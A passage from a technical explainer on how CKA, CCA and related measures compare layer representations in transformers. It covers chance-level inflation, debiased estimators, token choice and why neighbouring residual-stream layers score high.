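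Small stretches have little effect on CKA. *POUR* (2025) proves that an uneven stretch of size ε lowers CKA from 1 by at most order ε. Stretching the second coordinate of the four-point data by 10%, for example, gives 0.999. The direction of the stretch also matters. A fourfold stretch of the first coordinate, which is already the larger one, gives 0.97, while the same stretch of the second gives 0.47.

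*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* defends CKA's sensitivity to invertible linear maps with the example of batch normalization, which applies such a map but changes how a network behaves.

### The layer-matching test

The best-known evidence for CKA comes from a 2019 test in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with identical architecture on small photographs, each from different random starting weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They argued that under a good measure, the most similar layer should be the one at the same position.

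| Measure | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 |

Excluding the output layer leaves nine candidate layers in these ten-layer networks, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Most CCA variants did no better, and changing the SVCCA threshold didn't help. The gap between linear HSIC and linear CKA comes entirely from the normalization.

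The architecture may be part of the reason. The layers of a convolutional network differ greatly in width, and CCA is more likely to find a high correlation by chance when a layer is wide. The layers of a transformer's residual stream all have the same width.

Kornblith and colleagues ran the same test on the English–German translation transformers described in the previous section. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward. The researchers recorded activations at four points in each sublayer: after normalization, after the learned scaling of each column, after the attention or feed-forward operation, and after adding the result to the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

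| Measure | Residual stream | Normalization | Scaling | Attention or feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 90.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 95.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 75.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 84.7 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| PWCCA | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 36.9 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 |
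| Linear CKA | 73.6 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 90.0 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 |

Linear CKA no longer has a large advantage. In the residual stream it scores 73.6%, slightly below SVCCA's 75.9%, and only linear regression scores lower. Plain CCA, the weakest measure on the convolutional networks, scores 90.9% or 95.2%, depending on whether one squares the correlations.

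Linear CKA clearly outperforms the CCA measures only after the scaling step, where its accuracy rises from 78.6% to 95.6% while theirs stays the same. The learned scaling factors evidently carry information about a sublayer's position, which only a measure sensitive to stretching can detect.

The weighting may also explain the low figure for the residual stream. Each sublayer adds to a running sum, so large components can persist through many sublayers, and a measure that depends mostly on them can't easily distinguish one depth from the next. The RBF kernel at σ = 0.4 gives more weight to tokens that lie close together, and it has the highest score, 98.1%. But Kornblith and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the score drops to 76.2% at σ = 0.2.

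The 99.3% result is therefore no reason to prefer linear CKA over SVCCA for a residual stream. The transformer results come from small translation encoders, so they don't show which measure is better for today's language models either. They suggest reporting a second measure alongside linear CKA, such as CCA with enough tokens or RBF CKA at more than one bandwidth.

### Later tests on language models

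Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was more similar to all the other layers of that model than to layer 7 of the second model. Under CKA, it was more similar to the second model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model.

This is consistent with the table above, even though PWCCA beats linear CKA there in the residual stream, because the two tests measure different things. Kornblith and colleagues only rank the layers of the other network. PWCCA can rank them correctly while giving all of them low scores, and Ding and colleagues object to low scores across models. Neither test is much evidence about two layers of a single model.

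*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 similarity measures and includes a test of whether similarity falls as the distance between layers grows. For BERT trained to classify film reviews, the rank correlation between the similarity of two layers and their closeness was 0.96 for CKA, 0.64 for SVCCA and 1.00 for PWCCA. On the other five tests with the same model and data, CKA and SVCCA differed by 0.05 or less. Across all tests and models, CKA ranked first for language, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

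The layer test assumes that distant layers should be less similar. A measure therefore scores lower if it correctly detects that representations return towards an earlier state, as Voita and colleagues found in the top layers of their masked language model.

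## How the choice of tokens, sample size and estimator changes the score

The columns of two layers always correlate a little by chance in a finite sample, so even unrelated layers have a CKA score above 0. Their average score, called the chance level, depends on the number of rows n and the width d, and can be high.

### What unrelated layers score

Suppose every entry of both activation matrices is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers are then isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. A row's dot product with itself, on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, is about d, because it is the sum of d squares that average 1. The dot product of two different rows averages 0, and its square averages d.

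In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal entries contribute about nd². The products of off-diagonal entries are positive as often as negative, so they roughly cancel. In the denominator the off-diagonal entries are squared and can't cancel, so they add about n²d. This gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 4,096 dimensions (d) and 1,000 samples (n), two unrelated layers score about 0.80. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives a chance level on the order of d/n, which agrees with this formula when n is much larger than d.

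For CCA, the rescaled components of each layer span a random d-dimensional subspace of the n − 1 dimensions that remain after centering. On average, such a subspace contains a fraction d/(n − 1) of a random direction's squared length, so the mean squared canonical correlation is about d/(n − 1) while d is below n. When d is n or more, every correlation is 1, as Theorem 1 implies. The mean of the unsquared correlations is higher than the mean of the squared ones when d is small, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

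Real layers have lower chance levels for CKA because most of their variance lies in a few directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure this concentration with an effective dimension:

γ = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of component i. γ equals d when all components have equal variance, and 1 when one component has all the variance. Repeating the calculation above with unequal variances replaces d with γ, so the chance level for two layers with the same γ is γ/(n + γ). If one component accounts for half the variance, as can happen when a layer has a few huge activations, γ is at most 4, and the chance level with 1,000 rows is at most 0.004.

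CCA gives every component the same weight, so its chance level doesn't fall when variance is concentrated in a few components. SVCCA's does, but only because SVCCA drops the low-variance components. If it keeps p components of one layer and q of the other, the mean squared correlation expected by chance is max(p, q)/(n − 1), where n is the sample size.

| Width d | Rows n | CKA, isotropic | CKA, γ = 50 | CCA, mean squared correlation |
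|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.04 |

These figures assume independent rows. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from 20 texts carry less information than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts, and the chance level is higher than the one in the table.

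### Inflation between related layers

The layers of one model are clearly related, so chance alone rarely explains a high score between them. But a small sample also inflates the scores of related layers. If C is the CKA that an unlimited sample would give, the same calculation for normally distributed data gives an expected score of about

(nC + γ) / (n + γ)

This is a weighted average of C and 1, and the weight on 1 is the chance level. In an isotropic layer with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 rows, true similarities of 0.25 and 0.75 give scores of 0.85 and 0.95. The difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so a heatmap of such scores looks almost uniformly bright. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, with a fixed number of samples, CKA between two partly related isotropic representations tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever their true similarity.

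The inflation can also vary within one similarity matrix. If γ is larger in the middle layers than elsewhere, their scores are inflated more, and those layers can look more alike than they are.

### Debiased CKA

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, where each row is compared with itself. The debiased estimator leaves these entries out. If K̃ and L̃ are the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of ones, it estimates HSIC as

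HSIC(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term sums the products over all pairs of different rows. The other two terms account for centering without reintroducing the self-comparisons. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. It ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated layers score close to 0, sometimes slightly below.

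The debiased CKA estimate is still biased in general, even though each of the three HSIC estimates in its ratio is correct on average. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a squared distance between the two centered kernels, which does have an unbiased estimator because it adds and subtracts HSIC terms without dividing by them.

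Chun and colleagues show that a score debiased for the number of rows is too low when a researcher records only some of a system's units. In their approximation, recording 100 random units from each of two systems with an effective dimension of 100 roughly halves the score. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but it doesn't arise for a residual stream if the researcher keeps all the columns.

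*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares standard and debiased CKA scores, first on pairs of matrices filled with random numbers. Both matrices had 1,024 rows. The first had 1,024 columns, and the second had between 10 and 250,000. The standard score rose steeply as the number of columns in the second matrix increased, while the debiased score stayed near 0.

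The study then compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same images. As a control, it shuffled the order of the images in the brain data, which destroys any real correspondence. Standard CKA barely fell, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Debiased CKA was about 0 for all the shuffled data and for the unshuffled MEG data, and slightly positive for the unshuffled fMRI scans. Only the debiased scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

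Where the fMRI scans matched the networks, the difference between standard CKA and its value on shuffled data was roughly equal to the debiased score. The formula for related layers predicts this when γ is small compared with n. These data had at most 1,854 images, and some brain areas had more measurement points than images. A similarity matrix for a wide language model has the same problem if it is computed from a few hundred texts.

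### Shuffling as a check for any measure

The shuffled control also works for measures that have no debiased version, including SVCCA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses it to correct scores. A researcher shuffles the rows of one layer 200 to 500 times, recalculates the score each time and sets τ to roughly the 95th percentile of the results. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

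In the example above, s is 0.85 and τ is about 0.80, so the calibrated score is close to the true value of 0.25. In the study, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles take only 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. If the rows are tokens, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping into texts, for example by moving whole texts.

Calibration can change a conclusion. The study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images, and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. This score's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. Part of the inflation came from taking the maximum, because deeper models have more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high score. The study removed this part by repeatedly shuffling the data and taking the maximum after each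 shuffle.

### Large samples in small batches

More rows reduce the inflation, but the size of a Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of rows. Minibatch CKA splits the sample into batches and calculates the three HSIC terms in each. It averages each term over the batches before taking the ratio.

This works only with the debiased HSIC terms. With the standard terms, the chance level depends on the batch size, not the total sample size. With 256-row batches, two unrelated isotropic layers with 4,096 dimensions would score 0.94 regardless of the number of batches.

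*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the debiased estimator because it is part of the minibatch method. The study loads its data in blocks but joins them into one table of 25,000 rows before applying the estimator. In its shuffled control, debiased CKA was at most 0.00054.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA between two vision models on ImageNet, which has more than a million images. But a large sample can still mislead if it is unrepresentative. Across 64 vision models and 23 datasets, the score for a pair of models could vary quite a lot between datasets, especially if their average similarity was moderate. The study compares separate models, but its result is a reason to check a layer-similarity matrix on more than one kind of text.

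### Last token, average or every position

A researcher also has to choose how a text's token vectors become rows.

- **The last token** gives one row per text. In a model that predicts the next word, this vector produces the prediction. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, use it for this reason.
- **The average** also gives one row per text. It removes differences between tokens within a text, so the score reflects only differences between texts.
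- **Every position** can mean one row per token, which gives many more rows and includes differences between words and positions. It can also mean joining a text's token vectors end to end into one very long row.

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of tokens can affect CKA. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, English sentences from novels and their Italian translations. At each depth, they compared the two versions using the last token, the average of the last 20 tokens, and the last 20 joined end to end. This comparison doesn't measure how similar any two layers are.

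They also used two measures based on nearest neighbours. Neighbourhood overlap is the share of a sentence's nearest neighbours that the two languages have in common. Information imbalance measures how highly a sentence's nearest neighbour in one language ranks among its neighbours in the other. The translations were most similar in the middle layers under all three measures and all three token choices.

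The measures disagreed elsewhere. For the last token, CKA at the final layer was only 0.059. For the 20 joined tokens, CKA was very high in the first layers, while the other two measures showed little similarity. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that the high score is an artefact of the number of dimensions. Joining the tokens gives 20 × 7,168 = 143,360 dimensions, and the samples contained 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs. For isotropic data of that shape, the chance level of CKA is at least 0.98. The real data are not isotropic, so this doesn't prove the explanation, but computing CKA with a debiased estimator or with the sentence pairings shuffled would test it.

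The score for the last token is probably low because, near the output, that token's vector mostly serves to predict the next token, which differs between English and Italian. Neighbourhood overlap was also low there, at 0.031.

### When the first layer scores near zero

Ogawa and colleagues used CKA to choose which layers of a model to fine-tune. They compared each layer's input with its output and took a low score to mean that the layer changes the representation a lot. In RoBERTa-base, an encoder similar to BERT, the first layer scored close to 0 on every task, which would make it by far the most important layer.

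The near-zero CKA score for encoders is an artefact of the choice of token. The researchers used the classification token, a special token at the start of every text. Before the first layer, its vector contains nothing about the rest of the text and is identical in every example, so centering leaves a matrix of zeros. CKA is then 0/0, which is undefined, and the score depends on how the code handles that case.

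Ogawa and colleagues found that including the first layer in the selection for fine-tuning changed the average result by less than 0.2 percentage points, so they left it out.

The same thing can happen in a model that predicts the next word if every prompt ends in the same token, such as a question mark. Any sample in which most texts end alike has a milder version of this problem. Acevedo and colleagues dropped the last two tokens of every sentence because they were always punctuation and made the sentences look trivially similar.

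### Different calculations with the same name

The HSIC estimator is one of the choices that separate the 12 versions of CKA that Cloos and colleagues found. They list three estimators: the standard one, the debiased one, and a third that centers the Gram matrices first and then uses only the entries below the diagonal. The four-point data from the earlier sections, with the second coordinate multiplied by 4, give these values:

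| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard linear CKA | 0.47 |
| Entries below the diagonal only | 0.16 |
| Debiased linear CKA | −0.04 |
| Angle (arccosine of standard CKA) | 1.08 |

The angle is a distance, so 0 means identical and larger values mean less similar. Four tokens are an extreme case, and the three estimators converge as the sample grows. If only these four tokens matter, 0.47 is the exact score. The debiased value estimates the score for the larger population the tokens were sampled from, and it is very noisy with four tokens.

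Cloos and colleagues tested the versions on pairs of datasets with 40 rows and 20 columns, adding different amounts of noise. No simple conversion, such as rescaling, turned one version's scores into another's. Scores of 0.8 in two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model and texts.

CCA has similar problems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that the mean correlation between unrelated layers peaks when the dimension d is about equal to the sample size n, then falls in proportion to n/d, although the nonzero correlations stay at 1. Dividing the sum of the correlations by d, instead of by the number that can be nonzero, would produce this fall.

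### What a paper needs to report

To make a similarity matrix interpretable, a paper should state:

- the texts, the number of rows and the width of the layers
- where in each layer the researchers recorded the vectors
- which tokens they used, whether they averaged or joined them, and how they treated special tokens
- for CKA, the kernel and its bandwidth, the HSIC estimator, and the batch size if they used batches
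- for SVCCA, the threshold, the number of components kept in each layer, and whether they squared the correlations
- the scores for the same layers after shuffling the rows of one of them

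## Why neighbouring layers score high

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers share content even before training. How similar this makes them depends on the size of the updates. A few simplifying assumptions give a formula for this similarity, which can be compared with real models.

### What addition alone produces

Let X be the centered activation matrix before a layer and F the centered matrix of the updates that the layer adds, so the next activation matrix is Y = X + F. Assume that the update is uncorrelated with the stream, so XᵀF = 0. Assume also that it has the same covariance shape as the stream and a fraction e² of its variance, so FᵀF = e²XᵀX. Then

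XᵀY = XᵀX and YᵀY = (1 + e²)XᵀX

The column form of CKA gives

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · (1 + e²)‖XᵀX‖) = 1 / (1 + e²)

If k layers each add an update of this kind, each update multiplies the variance by 1 + e², and CKA between the first and last is (1 + e²)⁻ᵏ. With e = 0.3, neighbouring layers score 0.92 and layers ten apart score 0.42.

Under the same assumptions, every canonical correlation between neighbouring layers is 1/√(1 + e²), so SVCCA is 0.96 for neighbouring layers and 0.65 for layers ten apart. Cosine similarity is the same if each update is perpendicular to its token's vector and e times as long. In this baseline, CKA is the square of the other two measures.

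No real model meets these conditions exactly, and the result is sensitive to the shape of the update. The table shows four updates, each with 9% of the stream's variance.

| Update | CKA between neighbours |
|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, same covariance shape as the stream | 0.92 |
| Uncorrelated, same spread of variances, but in directions the stream doesn't use | 0.996 |
| Uncorrelated, all in one unused direction (stream with effective dimension 50) | 0.84 |
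| A scaled copy of the stream | 1 |

The formula therefore gives an illustrative value for comparison, not a lower limit. If updates have about 9% of the residual stream's variance, adding them to the stream is enough to explain a score of 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but a score of 0.98 needs a further explanation.

A constant e also means that updates grow with the stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) instead assumes that updates stay the same size and the stream starts from zero, and derives a CKA of i/j between layer i and a later layer j. Layers 1 and 2 then score 0.5, while layers 31 and 32 score 0.97, although every layer adds the same amount. Late neighbours can therefore score high simply because the stream has become large.

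### How much each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues point out that normalization before each sublayer gives all sublayer outputs the same expected length at the start of training, while the residual stream gets longer as each output is added. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

In the trained Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's contribution divided by the length of the residual stream is fairly steady in the first half of the model and drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rises again only in the last few layers. These ratios were measured on ten grade-school math problems. If nothing else changed, neighbouring layers in the second half would be more similar than those in the first half, except near the output.

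The direction of the contributions also matters, because an update that points along the stream lengthens it without turning it. Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine between the first layer's contribution and the stream is near zero. The cosine is then mostly positive for a few layers and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive again around the middle, at about the depth where the contributions shrink. The smaller contributions and the positive cosine both make neighbouring late layers point in more similar directions.

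In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's vector before each attention and feed-forward sublayer of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 text samples. As expected, cosine similarity between successive recordings increased with depth, even though the steps between them also grew in absolute size, most steeply in the final third of the network. Correlations between successive recordings of individual coordinates were above 0.8 even in early layers. The vector changed less across attention sublayers than across feed-forward sublayers.

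Gahtan and colleagues measured both update size and CKA, so their results can be compared directly with the baseline. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through 16 language models and averaged the token vectors within each passage. Their ratio r is the length of the update divided by the length of the stream after the addition, so the baseline becomes 1 − r².

| Model | Layers | Mean r | Baseline CKA, 1 − r² | Measured CKA between neighbours |
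|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The comparison is approximate because r includes the mean vector, which CKA removes by centering. But in five of the six models, the measured score is well above the baseline. Across all 16 models, the average score between neighbours ranges from 0.86 to 0.99.

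Neighbouring layers probably score high because each layer computes its update from the residual stream, so texts that lie close together before the layer tend to receive similar updates and stay close together. In the six models above, CKA between the updates of consecutive layers averages 0.60 to 0.85.

Gahtan and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating how similar the layers would be under different assumptions about the updates. With the measured update sizes and no correlation between updates, the calculation underestimates the similarity for all 16 models. Adding the measured similarity between updates makes it overestimate for all 16, so correlated updates are more than enough to explain the excess over the baseline.

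### The jump after the embedding

The first layer is the main exception to the similarity between neighbouring layers. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed GPT-2 sequences of 512 randomly chosen tokens. The vectors' average length grew 10.9-fold from the embedding (layer 0) to layer 1, and 110-fold from the embedding to the last layer. The cosine similarity between the embedding and every later layer was close to 0.

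The embedding can still be present in full after the first layer even if its cosine with the layer's output is near zero, because the layer can add a much longer update to it. If the update is perpendicular to the embedding and makes the vector 10.9 times as long, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1/10.9, or about 0.09. The baseline for CKA is the square of that, about 0.008. A cosine near zero is therefore not evidence that the first layer erases the embedding.

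Song and Zhong found that the average vectors for successive token positions trace a similar smooth curve in nearly every layer. They use the jump to argue that residual connections can't account for this consistency. Their evidence supports that conclusion for the step from the embedding to layer 1, but it is weaker for the later layers. From layer 1 to the last layer, vector length grows about tenfold over 11 layers, or 23% per layer. Even if perpendicular updates caused all of this growth, neighbouring layers would have a cosine similarity of 0.81, enough for much of the geometry to carry over.

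The diffusion language model LLaDA-8B shows the same exception, with clearly lower similarity between the embedding and the first layer. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports an average cosine of 0.930 between the model's neighbouring layers, measured over ten math problems and all 64 passes of filling in masked tokens. The lower similarity at the first layer stands out on most of these passes. The pattern is much the same on two other reasoning tasks and in the version without instruction tuning.

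A cosine of 0.930 corresponds to a perpendicular update about 40% as long as the residual stream. Neighbouring layers can therefore score high even when each layer changes the stream substantially. The study similarly describes the updates as bounded corrections, not as signs of idle layers.

Including the embedding can change a similarity matrix's appearance considerably. In GPT-2, the embedding (layer 0) would add a dark row and column along the edge. Gahtan and colleagues leave the embedding out, so their averages for neighbouring layers don't include the jump from the embedding to the first layer.

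### Cosine similarity against CKA

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (*Tracing Representation Progression*, 2024) tested whether comparing layers' vectors directly with cosine similarity agrees with CKA. They trained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with 384 dimensions, on two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. For each layer, they took the vector used for classification, subtracted the mean over all images and calculated its cosine similarity with the same image's vector in the last layer.

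The cosine, averaged over images, rose towards the last layer much as CKA did. Across all pairs of layers, it also increased steadily as the layers got closer. The CIFAR-10 model changed quickly in its early layers and then levelled off, while the ImageNet model kept changing throughout, so the cosine between its most distant layers was close to zero. A few individual images had negative cosines between distant layers. The cosine also rose as layers got closer in both the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

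CKA and cosine similarity can agree in pattern without agreeing in level. Gahtan and colleagues summarize a similarity matrix by its effective depth, which is 1 divided by the average of all its entries, including the diagonal. Converting their results for OLMo-2-7B back into averages gives 0.85 for CKA and 0.58 for cosine similarity. Cosine had the lower average in all seven models they compared, whereas in the additive baseline it is always at least as high as CKA. Something therefore turns the vectors without disturbing the arrangement that CKA measures. This could be a rotation, a change in small components or, if the cosines use uncentered vectors, a shift common to all texts.

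Jiang and colleagues infer from the matching trends that there is little or no rotation between layers. This evidence is indirect, because two measures can both fall as layers get further apart, but for different reasons. Testing for rotation directly requires a method such as orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best aligns two layers.

### Does the geodesic assumption explain the pattern?

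Jiang and colleagues also offer a theory of why similarity rises as layers get closer. It rests on earlier work by Gai and Zhang, who argued that residual networks trained with weight decay tend towards a geodesic, the shortest path between the distribution of input vectors and the distribution of output vectors. Jiang and colleagues assume that a transformer has reached such a path by the end of training. In their proof, this means that every vector moves along a straight line in equal steps:

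h(x) = (1 − x)h(0) + x·h(1)

Here x is the fraction of the depth covered, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The paper's Theorem 2.1 states that for any three layers in order, the second has a higher cosine similarity to the third than the first does.

The proof needs nothing about transformers beyond the straight line. If both endpoints have length 1 and their cosine is c, the derivative of the cosine between h(x) and h(1) is

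(1 − c²)(1 − x) / ‖h(x)‖³

This is positive everywhere before the endpoint unless the endpoints are parallel. (The published derivation has an error in one derivative, but it doesn't affect the conclusion.) In other words, as a vector moves in a straight line towards an endpoint, its direction gets steadily closer to the endpoint's. The observed pattern follows almost immediately from the assumption that the layers lie in order along a line.

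Similarity can also fall steadily with distance between layers when the representations do not follow a straight path. This happens in the additive baseline, where every update is perpendicular to everything before it, so the path turns at a right angle at every layer. A theory meant to explain the pattern must therefore predict something that unrelated updates would not produce.

Measurements in language models contradict the predictions of a straight-line path. As a vector moves along a straight line, the cosine between the vector and its direction of travel can only rise. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that this cosine goes from mostly positive to mostly negative within the first half of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the path through Llama 3.1 8B as curved, based on its main principal components. In LLaDA-8B, each update has a positive cosine with the direction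 from the current state to the final one, but on a straight line that cosine would be exactly 1.

These models differ from the small vision transformers trained by Jiang and colleagues, who say the assumption may hold only approximately. For large language models, the assumption restates the observation more strongly than the data support. Addition explains why similarity declines with distance between layers, and it requires fewer assumptions.

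### Removing or weakening the skip connection

Intervening in a model's architecture gives stronger evidence than fitting a curve to the model's activations. A skip connection, or residual connection, carries the stream past a sublayer so that the sublayer's output can be added to it. In an early test on image models, reported in *Do Vision Transformers See like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu et al. (2021) removed a skip connection from a vision transformer. Similarity fell between the layers before that point and the layers after it. They concluded that skip connections strongly propagate features from lower to higher layers.

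*All are Worth Words* (2022) compares versions of a transformer that generates images by removing noise. Some versions have long skip connections, which carry vectors from early layers directly to late ones. When the model added these vectors to the stream, or had no long connections, neighbouring layers had similar representations under CKA. When it joined each early vector end to end with the current one and passed the result through a learned linear layer, neighbours had low similarity. The linear layer can mix or discard any part of the current stream, so the model no longer has to preserve it.

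Jiang and colleagues trained nine-layer networks without attention on handwritten digits, some with skip connections and some without. They applied the final classifier to every layer and checked whether its accuracy rose along with the layer's similarity to the last layer. With skip connections, accuracy, cosine similarity and CKA followed the same trend. Without them, CKA could be high where accuracy and cosine similarity were not. Skip connections thus help to keep the vectors readable by the same classifier, in addition to keeping the arrangement of examples similar.

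Gahtan and colleagues weakened the skip connections instead of removing them. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and multiplied the stream by a constant factor before adding each sublayer's output. Each layer has two sublayers, so a factor of 0.5 halves the incoming stream twice, leaving a quarter of it.

| Factor at each sublayer | CKA between neighbours | Validation loss at the end |
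|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 3.35 |

The unmodified model has a high final loss because it overfitted. Its best loss, earlier in training, was 1.56. The two models with the weakest connections never got below 3.35, which is what a model achieves by predicting characters from their overall frequencies.

The experiment shows that the skip connection contributes to the similarity, but it dropped sharply only in models that failed to learn. It is therefore hard to say how similar the layers of a working model without strong skip connections would be. In the second row, where the factor is 0.75, only 56% of the incoming stream survives each layer directly, yet CKA is almost unchanged, so the sublayer outputs must preserve much of the arrangement themselves.

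### What untrained networks score

A network with random weights has the same additive structure as a trained one but has learned nothing, so comparing the two is the most direct way to separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Gahtan and colleagues calculated effective depth for both kinds of network. The table below shows their results converted to average CKA over all pairs of layers. The baseline column assumes equal, uncorrelated updates.

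| Model | Layers | Baseline | Untrained | Trained | Trained, tokens rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
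| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The last column corrects for a distortion that arises during training. In many trained models, the first token of a text has a vector much longer than normal, up to 310 times in Llama 3.1 8B, which can dominate the average for the whole text. Gahtan and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after scaling every token's vector to length 1. This removed nearly all of the apparent difference between the trained and untrained Llama models. Rescaling did not change the result for the untrained Gemma model, which has no such long vectors.

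All eight untrained models score well above the baseline. These models have learned nothing, so the extra similarity must come from their architecture and weight initialization. Even a random layer computes its update from the residual stream, and similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, so correlated updates are partly a result of the architecture.

Gahtan and colleagues emphasize how little training changes the result. The largest difference they report between trained and untrained models is 0.018, but they divide effective depth by the number of layers, which makes differences look small. For Qwen3.5-4B, a difference of 0.013 on their scale corresponds to a rise in average CKA from 0.67 to 0.93.

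Training also raises the score in some models and lowers it in others. With rescaled tokens, the trained OLMo and Llama models score within 0.05 of their untrained versions, the Qwen models score 0.19 to 0.26 higher, and Gemma scores about 0.17 lower. In Pythia-1.4B, the average score without rescaling fell from 0.93 after 2 billion training tokens to 0.70 after 300 billion. Oversized first tokens may account for most of that decline, because rescaling brings the final model back to about 0.9.

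These averages include distant pairs as well as neighbours. Similarity generally falls with distance, so neighbours in the untrained networks should score higher than 0.67 to 0.91, and training can raise their scores only by a limited amount. Most of the high similarity between neighbouring layers therefore comes from addition and from updates that depend on the stream, both of which are present before training. Training has a larger effect on how quickly similarity declines over many layers, and that effect differs between model families.

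## Blocks of similar layers in the similarity matrix

If every layer changes the residual stream by the same relative amount, the additive baseline gives a score that depends only on how far apart two layers are, so scores in the similarity matrix fall evenly away from the diagonal. A block breaks this pattern because two layers inside it score higher than two layers the same distance apart on opposite sides of its edge. In the invented six-layer matrix from the first section, layers 1 and 3 score 0.90, while layers 3 and 5, also two layers apart, score 0.55.

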